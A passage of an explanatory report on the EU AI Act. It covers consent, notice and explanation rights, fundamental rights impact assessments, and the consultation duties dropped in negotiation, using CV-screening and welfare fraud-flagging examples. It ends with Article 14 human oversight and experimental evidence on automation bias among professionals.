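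Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, which is more useful than a notice. Someone who faces a decision based on a listed high-risk system can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Ullstein and colleagues point out that Recital 93 says deployers should also tell people about this right, but Article 86 doesn't require them to. Without that duty, some people may never hear of the right and so are unlikely to use it.

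The AI literacy duty in Article 4 extends only to the staff of providers and deployers and to others who operate AI on their behalf. It does not require them to inform affected persons, although the Act's definition of AI literacy covers the knowledge of affected persons too. Providers and deployers must, however, consider the people on whom they will use the system when they decide what their staff should learn.

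The Omnibus softened this duty and added that companies need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy in any individual. In the recital explaining the change, the European Parliament and Council cite the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. They add that the Commission and the member states should support training, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. A company could meet the duty by having rejected applicants talk to its recruiters, but a short online course would probably also be enough.

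### The case where a company must ask

Article 60 allows providers to test a high-risk system on real people before launch. The national authority must approve the test plan, though in most cases no reply within 30 days counts as approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended by six more.

Under Article 61, the provider must obtain each person's free and informed consent before the test, after explaining its purpose and length, the right to refuse, and how to have the system's predictions or decisions reversed or disregarded. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their data deleted. In law enforcement, the authorities may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people concerned.

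This is the strongest protection in any of the articles discussed here, because a single person's refusal has legal force. Ullstein and colleagues place the matching recital in their "consult or involve" group, which seems generous. Someone asked to let a prototype score their CV can refuse, much like a patient asked to join a drug trial, but they can't change the system or stop its launch, and the provider doesn't have to ask what they thought of it.

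The new ban on sexual deepfakes similarly depends on consent. It lets people refuse to be depicted this way but gives them no part in designing the AI system.

### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a vendor first puts a CV-screening tool on the market in January 2028, after the rules for listed high-risk uses have started to apply. The tool ranks applicants by how well they fit a job. A private logistics company buys it and uses it to decide whom to interview. The table shows who must inform whom, and about what.

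| When | Who must act | Who learns what | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a trial on real applicants, if the vendor holds one | Vendor | Applicants learn the purpose, the length and their rights, and must consent | 60–61 |
| Before the launch | Vendor | The public can find the vendor and the tool in the EU database | 49 |
| With the sale | Vendor | The company gets instructions on the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight | 13 |
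| Before first use | Company | Workers' representatives and affected workers learn that workers will be subject to the tool | 26(7) |
| No fixed time | Company | Applicants learn that they are subject to the tool | 26(11) |
| At the first interaction, if the tool includes a chatbot | Vendor, through the design | Applicants learn that they are dealing with AI | 50(1) |
| After a rejection, on request | Company | The applicant gets an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | 86 |

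The vendor must therefore ask applicants for their consent if it tests the tool on them before launch. Neither the vendor nor the company ever has to ask applicants for their opinion or consult the company's recruiters, who will work with the rankings every day.

The duty to inform workers under Article 26(7) may not apply if the company uses the tool only to screen outside applicants. The duty covers workers who "will be subject to" the system, and an outside applicant is not yet a worker, so a lawyer could argue that the company has nobody to inform. A cautious company would tell the works council anyway, since giving notice is cheaper than a dispute. If the company also uses the tool for internal promotions, its staff are clearly subject to it, so the duty applies.

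An applicant will also struggle to find out where the tool is used. The vendor has to register it, but only public authorities and those acting for them have to register their use of a system. The database would therefore show that the tool exists, but not that the logistics company uses it.

Every entry in the table except the chatbot notice also applies only if the tool is high-risk, which the vendor assesses itself. If the vendor concludes that its tool performs only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format, it must register that conclusion, but the company using the tool then has no duty under Article 26 to tell applicants anything. A tool that ranks people should not qualify for this exception, because the Act always treats profiling in the listed areas as high-risk.

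The Act doesn't require the company to make a fundamental rights impact assessment, since it is a private firm that provides no public service, but data protection law may require it to assess the tool and seek people's views where appropriate. Article 2(11) of the Act leaves member states free to keep or adopt rules that favour workers, and to encourage collective agreements that do so. If the company had signed an agreement with a union to negotiate over new hiring software, that agreement would give its staff more influence than anything in the table, but it would not cover applicants unless the union chose to speak for them.

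### A missed opportunity, or a product-safety law

Ullstein and colleagues call the Act a missed opportunity. They argue that technology companies have failed to build lasting ways for local people to influence products sold around the world, and that the Act could have given companies a reason to invest in them.

People who know what a company has promised can organise and hold it to account. But under the Act, most of the detailed documentation goes to authorities and business customers. Researchers and civil society organisations have no general right to see it, so they can't carry out independent audits. For example, a rejected applicant learns that a tool exists, but not how often it makes mistakes about people like them.

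On the other reading, the complaint is misplaced because the Act is built like a product-safety law, with conformity assessments, CE marks and market surveillance authorities. Such a law sets how safe a product has to be and leaves the method to the manufacturer. A toaster manufacturer, for example, must ensure that its toasters don't catch fire, but isn't expected to give buyers a say in the design. The Act still leaves room for participation, because someone has to decide what terms such as "acceptable" risk, "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data mean in practice.

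Standards and official guidance could widen those openings without a new law. The Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management and data, and on deployers' duties. European standards bodies are writing the harmonised standards and could ask providers to interview affected people before deciding which risks are acceptable. Ullstein and colleagues also recommend this route, so the two readings lead to some of the same advice. However, following a harmonised standard is voluntary, so a provider could skip the interviews and prove compliance another way.

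In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit for companies that have to comply with the Act. Instead of a checklist, it has seven connected work areas. One of them guides teams through consulting affected groups and including them in design. Companies using the toolkit must also justify why they need an AI system at all, a question that, in Hollanek and colleagues' reading, the Act treats as settled. They acknowledge that this goes beyond what the law requires. They developed the toolkit with an industry partner because studies they cite found that practitioners seldom use ethics toolkits.

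The disagreement is about whether a law like the AI Act could have included a duty to consult stakeholders. It probably could have, since the EU had already put a qualified duty to consult into its data protection law. In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to consult stakeholders meaningfully, including through participatory design. Legislators have revised the bill since 2019 and reintroduced it in June 2025, but it has not passed, which suggests that such a duty is harder to enact than to draft.

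A duty to consult would also have been easier to impose on some companies than on others. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a basic tension between participation, which is local, and commercial AI, which operates globally. The vendor in the example may sell to hundreds of employers in 20 countries, so it is hard to say which applicants it should talk to. They also see little room for participation in training the largest general-purpose models, and much more in systems adapted to a particular field, where local knowledge shapes the data. A CV-screening tool is such a system. The logistics company knows exactly who applies for its jobs and could invite 20 of them to a meeting. The criticism that the Act missed an opportunity is therefore more convincing for deployers than for providers. On stakeholder involvement, the Act requires deployers only to notify people, even though consulting them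 would be fairly cheap.

### Does protecting rights imply asking people?

Some advocates of participation try to derive a duty to involve stakeholders from the existing Act. Hollanek and colleagues come close when they treat stakeholder participation as fundamental to their "pro-justice" interpretation, which they believe captures the law's spirit and intent. The legal argument would be that Article 9 requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights, some of which only the people who would suffer them can see. A provider that never speaks to these people would therefore not comply with Article 9.

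The claim about knowledge is often true, as in Arnstein's Denver case, where residents corrected the planners. A CV-screening vendor might similarly not know that some blind applicants use software that produces oddly formatted CVs, which its tool then ranks last. But vendors can also discover such problems by running test CVs through the tool, comparing rejection rates between groups, reading published research, or hiring someone who has experienced them.

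The legal argument that Article 9 requires stakeholder involvement is weaker. The article covers only known or reasonably foreseeable risks, so a provider doesn't have to find every risk that exists. It also requires providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level but doesn't specify how. The legislators included stakeholder involvement in Recital 65 but not in Article 9, and a recital can't create an obligation that the article lacks.

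An authority could still use Recital 65 to decide whether a provider's risk measures were appropriate and which risks the provider should have foreseen. If organisations of blind people had complained for years about CV software, a vendor that never contacted any of them would find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable. The vendor's breach would be missing the risk, so a competitor that found the same problem in a research paper and fixed it would have complied without consulting anyone.

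Even if the full argument succeeded, it would not lead to participatory design, because the vendor would need affected people only as a source of information about risk. Applicants could explain what goes wrong with their CVs, but the vendor would still decide alone what to do about it.

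## Impact assessments and the duty to consult

A duty to consult affected people would fit best in Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must work out whom the system could harm and what they will do about it. The European Parliament wanted them to involve representatives of those people. The final article requires deployers to describe the people at risk but not to consult them.

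### Who must make an assessment

Article 27 applies only to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a surgical robot or other regulated product. It also leaves out AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the wording, which covers these deployers:

- **Public bodies**, such as a city or a state school.
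- **Private providers of public services**, such as a company that runs social housing.
- **Lenders and insurers** that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

A private bank that scores loan applicants must therefore make an assessment, but a car insurer or a private employer need not. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) calls for active participation in these assessments and criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

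The duty applies to the first use of a system. Afterwards, the deployer must update the assessment if it considers something has changed. In "similar cases" it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one made by the provider. This saves work, but a city could reuse a vendor's assessment of a system in another city, where the claimants have different problems.

### The six elements

Suppose a city wants to use an AI system that flags housing benefit claims for a fraud check. The table lists what Article 27 requires the city to describe, with a possible answer for each item.

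| Element | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the city will use the system | The system scores every new claim, and investigators look at the highest scores. |
| How long and how often the city will use it | Every working day for three years. |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Claimants and their households, especially those with irregular incomes. |
| The specific risks of harm to them, considering what the provider has disclosed | Late payments, and more investigations of single parents. |
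| How human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions | An investigator reads each flagged claim and can dismiss the flag. |
| What the city will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A complaints desk, and a rule on when to switch the system off. |

The list includes human oversight but not consultation, and an official could write all of this without speaking to anyone affected. The answers on affected groups and risks would probably suffer most, because officials tend to think of the groups they already have data on. They might not realise that counting changes of address makes a woman who has moved between shelters three times in a year look suspicious. Someone who works at a shelter could tell them in a short phone call.

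After completing the assessment, the city must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act, and send it the filled-out template. It does not need the authority's approval. When the city registers its use of the system in the EU database, it must include a summary of the findings, which claimants can look up. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million for breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 but leaves penalties for breaching the assessment duty in Article 27 to national law.

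### How consultation ended up in a recital

Neither the Commission's proposal of April 2021 nor the position the Council adopted in December 2022 required a fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament added this requirement, as Article 29a, in the amendments it passed on 14 June 2023. Its version covered nearly all deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including private employers.

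Parliament's text also required a deployer to notify the national authority and relevant stakeholders and, "to best extent possible", involve representatives of the people the system was likely to affect. Parliament named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies as examples, and gave them six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized firms could skip this step. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks was not allowed to use the system.

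A separate amendment would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 26(7) of the final Act instead requires employers to inform the representatives.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on a compromise in December 2023. They kept the assessment but narrowed the range of deployers it covers, and they removed the six-week consultation and the explicit duty to refrain. The consultation remains only as a sentence in Recital 96, under which deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", where appropriate, to collect the information they need, particularly in the public sector. These stakeholders include representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

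The change from "shall" to "could" removed the obligation, but in one respect the recital goes further than Parliament's article. Parliament wanted outsiders to give input into the assessment. Under Recital 96, they could also help design the measures for when something goes wrong. A city that followed the recital fully would let claimants' representatives help write its complaints procedure, which is closer to "collaborate" than to "consult" on IAP2's spectrum.

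The institutions negotiated in private, so the published versions show what was dropped but not who conceded it or what they got in return. One reasonable objection to Parliament's wording was that a small national equality body could have spent most of its time answering letters if every large employer, bank and public body had written to it about every high-risk system. That objection became much weaker once the negotiators reduced the number of deployers covered, and they could have kept the consultation at least for public bodies.

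Steele's *Connected Conversation* reports a discussion in which people who work on public participation worried that lawmakers had weakened it and left it optional. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines where the duty to carry out the assessment came from and sets out elements for a model template.

### The Commission's draft template

Under Article 27(5), the AI Office must write a questionnaire to help deployers with the fundamental rights impact assessment. It released a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, and anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027. Deployers must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027.

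The template follows the six elements of Article 27(1), none of which concerns consultation. According to the Commission's announcement, an accompanying notice explains, among other things, which deployers must make an assessment, when they must make it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The announcement does not mention consulting affected people as a topic of either document.

A question about consultation would be worth adding to the final template, which deployers will have to complete and submit. It could ask whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result. A questionnaire can't create a duty to consult that the article lacks, so a deployer could lawfully answer "nobody" and "nothing", but it would have to give those answers to an authority, which ALTAI never requires.

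The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. They have until 4 December 2026 to volunteer, and the Office may select among them to get a mix of uses, sizes and countries. These tests should show whether officials understand the questions, but are less likely to show whether the answers are right about claimants unless the deployers ask some claimants. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the template was being developed. The open survey partly meets that request, though it comes after the AI Office chose the structure and drafted the questions.

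*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes another tool, which Catalonia's data protection authority published in October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the rights it affects, gives each right four risk ratings, adds safeguards and calculates the remaining risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If the official using the tool has never heard about the women in the shelters, the score will be precise but will not account for them.

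*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through an assessment in five phases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers advice for researchers with EU grants and includes a section on participation.

### "Where appropriate" in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than the AI Act by requiring organisations to seek people's views "where appropriate". Ullstein and colleagues note that this duty is part of the data protection impact assessment, which an organisation must make before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(9) calls the people to be consulted "data subjects"; in a welfare system, they are the claimants.

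The strength of this duty depends on who decides when consultation is appropriate, and in practice the organisation decides first. The article also protects commercial and public interests and the security of the processing, so a city could argue that talking to claimants would teach fraudsters how to avoid being flagged. But the city can ask claimants which honest mistakes people make on the form, or why someone might move house three times, without revealing how the system weighs any factor.

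The EU's national data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on these assessments in 2017. They advised organisations to record their reasons if they did not seek people's views or went ahead against the views they received. Organisations could seek views in many ways, including through a survey or a question to staff representatives. On this reading, organisations should normally consult people and need a justification if they don't. The guidelines are not binding, however, and organisations don't have to publish their assessments, so a claimant would rarely find out the city's reasons.

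The Digital Omnibus made it easier to reuse the results of the data protection assessment. In the 2024 version of Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in instead. If the city has asked claimants for their views under the GDPR, it can use their answers in both assessments. If it has decided that asking them was not appropriate, it has no answers to reuse, and Article 27 does not require it to reconsider that decision.

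DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments. It puts the heading "Opinion of data subjects" in the data protection part, which is where the legal duty to consult lies. But an official who thinks data protection means passwords and storage periods may ask claimants only about those.

### Stronger duties for platform work

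The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, four months after the AI Act, has much firmer rules. It covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps that use automated systems to assign jobs to people, monitor them or suspend their accounts. It contains several duties to involve those people or their representatives:

- **Before processing their data (Article 8):** The platform must seek the views of the people who work through it, and of their representatives, for its data protection impact assessment. The words "where appropriate" are missing. It must also give the assessment to the workers' representatives.
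- **Before introducing or substantially changing an automated system (Article 13):** The platform must inform and consult workers' representatives, who can bring in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's proportionate costs.
- **While the system is running (Article 10):** At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

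The platform still makes the final decision, so this is not participatory design as the Scandinavian unions understood it. But the representatives see the assessment, can get independent advice and take part again after the launch, each of which would fill a gap in Article 27.

A directive binds the member states, which have to write it into national law, in this case by 2 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, although national labour law or the GDPR may still help them.

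The directive weakens the argument that a duty to consult is unworkable in EU technology law. The duty was easier to draft there because labour law already defines workers' representatives and what it means to consult them. Benefit claimants often lack such representatives, so a duty to consult them would have to specify who speaks for them. Parliament's draft of the AI Act dealt with this by naming existing institutions, such as equality bodies. That would have been simple to administer, but an equality body may know little more than the city about life in a shelter.

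### What the city must ask

This example assumes that the vendor launched the fraud-flagging system in 2028 and that the city first used it that year. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. If the system scores claimants by their personal circumstances, the vendor can't rely on the exception for minor tasks, because such scoring is profiling.

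| Law | Whom must the city ask? | Whom must it inform? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody. Recital 96 says it could involve claimants' representatives, experts and civil society. | The market surveillance authority, about the results |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Nobody | Claimants, that it uses the system on them |
| GDPR, Article 35(2) | Its own data protection officer, for advice | Nobody |
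| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Claimants or their representatives, where appropriate | Nobody |
| GDPR, Article 36 | The data protection authority, if its assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce enough | Nobody further |
| Platform Work Directive | Nobody, since claimants are not platform workers | Nobody |

The city must therefore always consult its own data protection officer, and sometimes a regulator. Only Article 35(9) of the GDPR can require it to consult claimants, and the city makes the first judgement about whether that is appropriate. A decision not to consult them would be hard to justify here, because the system affects people who may lose their rent money, and the city has their addresses and could reach some of them through shelters and tenants' associations.

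Suppose that a delivery platform introduces a similar system to flag couriers for suspected fraud. Under national law implementing the directive, the platform would have to seek the couriers' views, show their representatives the assessment and involve them in regular evaluations. The two systems could use nearly the same software and make the same kinds of mistakes. The couriers would get a say because of their relationship with the platform, even though a wrongly flagged claimant may be harmed just as much.

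The assessments may also come too late for the claimants. The GDPR assessment must come before the processing and the Article 27 assessment before deployment, but the city may already have signed a contract by then. In the discussion that Steele reports, Lucia Errandonea, who works on a Spanish project on participation in AI, argued for involving affected communities before procurement, since public bodies often buy AI from outside suppliers. People can then still help decide whether the service needs such a system at all and what the tender should require. Another participant proposed standing public panels, so that an authority would not have to recruit and train new people for every decision. A city with such a panel could ask claimants about the fraud system before speaking to any vendor, and later use their answers in both assessments.

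## Human oversight in law and in experiments

A city that carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how people will oversee its AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act, whose wording the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, requires that people be able to oversee the system. Experiments on whether people oversee such systems well have produced mixed results.

### What the provider builds and the deployer adds

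Article 14 of the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and testing. It must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

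The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The instructions for use must describe these measures. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context.

Whichever route the provider takes, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things. The table applies them to the CV-screening tool that a vendor sells to a logistics company. The features in the second and third columns are illustrations, as the article names only one device, a stop button "or a similar procedure".

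| The overseer must be able to | What the vendor could build in | What the company could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | A weekly chart of rejection rates by group | Time each week to study it |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has read the CV | Training with examples of wrong rankings |
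| Interpret the output correctly | A note on which parts of a CV lowered the score | Training on what the score does not measure |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that moves an applicant up or down | A rule that recruiters need no manager's approval to press it |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A stop button that puts applications on hold instead of rejecting them | Staff who can read CVs by hand in the meantime |

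The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor may argue that a simple tool needs less. As in the Guidelines, nobody has to use them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, likewise interprets the article as requiring that a human be able to override, but not that one be present.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A trainee who has to ask a manager before overriding a ranking arguably lacks authority, and a recruiter who has to check 300 CVs in a morning arguably lacks support. But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum number of overseers.

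Although the Omnibus softened the general duty on AI literacy, a company still needs properly trained people to oversee a high-risk system.

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody tells companies who the human overseer should be. The Act does answer this, but it lists qualities rather than a job title. McClune writes that the overseers are often senior employees whom companies dismissed and then hired back as contractors. Such a contractor may know the work better than anyone else at the company, but whether they can stop the system depends on their contract.

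### Two people for every match

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. Suppose a football stadium compares the faces at its gates with photographs of banned fans. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may not turn anyone away because of an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must also record who checked each identification, so an inspector can find out who confirmed a wrong one.

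A second check helps most if it is independent. Two stewards who both see "98% match" on the screen could easily make the same mistake, and the word "separately" in the AI Act does not clearly rule out showing both of them the score.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers some of the uses where errors do the most harm, since a wrong match by police can put someone in a cell. The reason for it is presumably practical, as a border post at night may have only one officer on duty. Even where the exception applies, under Article 26(10), police who use a system to identify someone from earlier recordings may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

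### What is left of the three models

Article 14 doesn't name any of the three oversight models in the Guidelines, but parts of each are recognisable.

**Human-in-command**, the power to decide whether and how to use a system, appears in Article 14 in a narrower form. The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, which is close to the Guidelines' wording. But Article 14 leaves out the system's wider economic and social effects, and it gives the power to whoever the deployer assigns, who may be a junior recruiter.

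Under the AI Act, human-in-the-loop oversight, the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, remains optional. An overseer must be able to override an output, but nobody has to review each output before it takes effect. The main exception is the two-person rule for biometric matches, which goes further than the Guidelines by requiring people to act.

The AI Act keeps only half of what the 2019 Guidelines called **human-on-the-loop**. Article 14 includes monitoring, but it covers high-risk AI systems only during "the period in which they are in use", so intervention during the design cycle no longer counts as human oversight. If a welfare office let claimants take part in designing its system, for example, their participation would not count.

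Current usage has moved the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three kinds of oversight, none of which takes place during design: approving each decision, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, or setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. It notes that all three were designed for a system that hands its output to a person. An AI agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and books interviews may offer no obvious moment for a check, in which case being able to stop it would matter more than being able to correct a single ranking.

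### Doubts that are older than the Act

In 2022 Ben Green published a critique of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) relies on it heavily. Green argued that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the policies can do damage even when everyone follows them. An agency can justify buying a flawed system by saying that an employee will check its output, and then avoid responsibility when the system harms someone. In the city's welfare office, the caseworker would be held responsible for the poor quality of a fraud-flagging system.

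The Act closes part of this loophole. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules on data, accuracy and risk management by promising that a recruiter will make the final decision. But the draft covers only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply was still to follow when the draft came out in May 2026.

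A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* has since supported Green's doubt about people's ability. As Wilson and colleagues summarise it, the analysis covered more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it otherwise.

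The meta-analysis sets a strict test, because it compares the human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a recruiter picks the better applicant 70% of the time, the tool 80%, and the two together 75%. The pair fails the test even though the tool has improved the recruiter's decisions. The pattern is still a problem for Article 14 because, as AI improves, an overseer's corrections could make the average decision worse in more and more tasks. The best defence is that Article 14 is meant to catch failures such as a tool rejecting nearly everyone over 55, even if the overseer makes the average decision slightly less accurate.

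### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's own research service, tested whether overseers do notice such things. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment with three steps:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Germany and Italy added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan in a game and decided how much of it to repay.
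2. The researchers trained AI models on the results, to predict who would do many sums or repay a lot. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two of these applicants, twelve times. Of these, 477 saw grades from a generic model, 474 saw grades from a fair one, and 460 had no AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

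The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had, and told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That group still followed its model as much as the other group followed the fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) add in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that the two groups also rated their models as equally fair. How much people said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they actually relied on it.

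This casts doubt on the part of Article 14 on automation bias, which depends on overseers' awareness. These overseers had been plainly warned about the system, but the warning made no measurable difference.

The generic model changed who was chosen. Without AI, a woman's chance of being chosen was about 4 percentage points higher than that of a man with otherwise similar characteristics, and professionals favoured applicants from their own country by about 3.5 points. With the fair model, the advantage for women disappeared. With the generic model, Italians were at a disadvantage. The generic model's effect on gender is less clear, so the nationality result is safer to cite. The conference paper reports that the model led to discrimination against women, but one passage in the full report says only that it reduced the existing discrimination against men, and another reports that the discrimination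 reversed among male professionals.

The professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a far better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say that they did not observe automation bias. Even this fairly weak influence was enough to pass some of the AI's discrimination on to the professionals' decisions. Professionals with the fair model also overrode it, partly to choose people who matched their own preferences, so their oversight also introduced bias of their own.

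Overriding the AI's advice also led to worse choices. Human resources professionals with the generic model chose applicants who had done 60 sums on average, compared with 59 for their colleagues without AI. If they had always taken the model's advice, the average would have been 65. The true gap between 60 and 65 is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a final test of the models.

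Without AI, the professionals did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random, which points to the study's main weakness. They had to guess from a stranger's age and income how many sums that person could do in five minutes, which recruiters do not do in their work. Their experience was of little use, and they did not learn during the experiment whether their choices had been good. The experiment shows that a professional background and a warning are not enough for good oversight, but it is much weaker evidence about a recruiter who has a real CV and knows the job.

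### Newer experiments

An American experiment found much heavier reliance on AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 participants to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or affiliations such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer" indicated their race. Each participant chose first without AI, and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers invented these recommendations so that they could control the amount of bias.

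*BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose the groups at equal rates without AI. With biased advice, they picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that participants relied on the advice this heavily even when the bias was only moderate.

The task probably explains much of the gap between 55% and 90%. When candidates are equally qualified, the AI's advice works as a tie-breaker, and participants can follow it without choosing someone they consider worse. The JRC's professionals had their own opinions of the applicants and acted on them. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, so the American result matters for hiring. But 90% is the highest figure, not the average, and it doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

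Medical studies come closer to ordinary work. In a randomised trial that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI were due to automation bias, meaning that they trusted the AI too much. Because this is a share of errors rather than of diagnoses, it could be high even if AI sharply reduced the total number of errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants relied on the AI more under time pressure and less if they reported more professional experience. They also relied on it more when they felt confident, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that they have checked anything.

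Other evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had looked for this bias, of which nine found it and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Workers who earn more by finishing faster have little reason to think carefully. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts do tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker evidence.

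The knee study does not fit this pattern well, because those clinicians read scans as part of their job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes the middle position that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Companies can change at least two of these factors.

### What would make oversight work

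This variation is the best argument against giving up on human oversight. If time pressure makes overseers worse and experience makes them better, a company can hire experienced people and give them time. Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise, set out four conditions. An overseer is effective only if all four hold, and the Act covers some of them better than others:

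- **Causal power:** the overseer has the means to intervene. Article 14 requires ways to override and stop the system, and Article 26(2) requires authority.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. Article 14 requires a system that people can understand and interpret, and Article 26(2) requires competence and training.
- **Self-control:** the overseer is in charge of their own actions and not, for example, exhausted. The nearest thing in the Act is the "necessary support" in Article 26(2).
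- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly. Neither article mentions motivation.

The Act is strongest on giving overseers the tools and knowledge they need, but the experiments also found problems in other areas. Professionals in the JRC's experiment could override every recommendation and knew which model was biased, yet many used that power to favour the applicants they liked. More training on how the model works would have done little to change this.

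Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend moving from individual overseers to a system of checks. Employers would give guidance on when to override, let overseers explain their overrides, show them data on their own performance and biases, and monitor the final decisions as well as the AI's output. The logistics company could do most of this cheaply. If it compared the applicants its recruiters rejected with those the tool rejected, it would soon see whether the overrides made hiring fairer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar view and treats oversight as first a question of how to organise work and then of how to design a screen.

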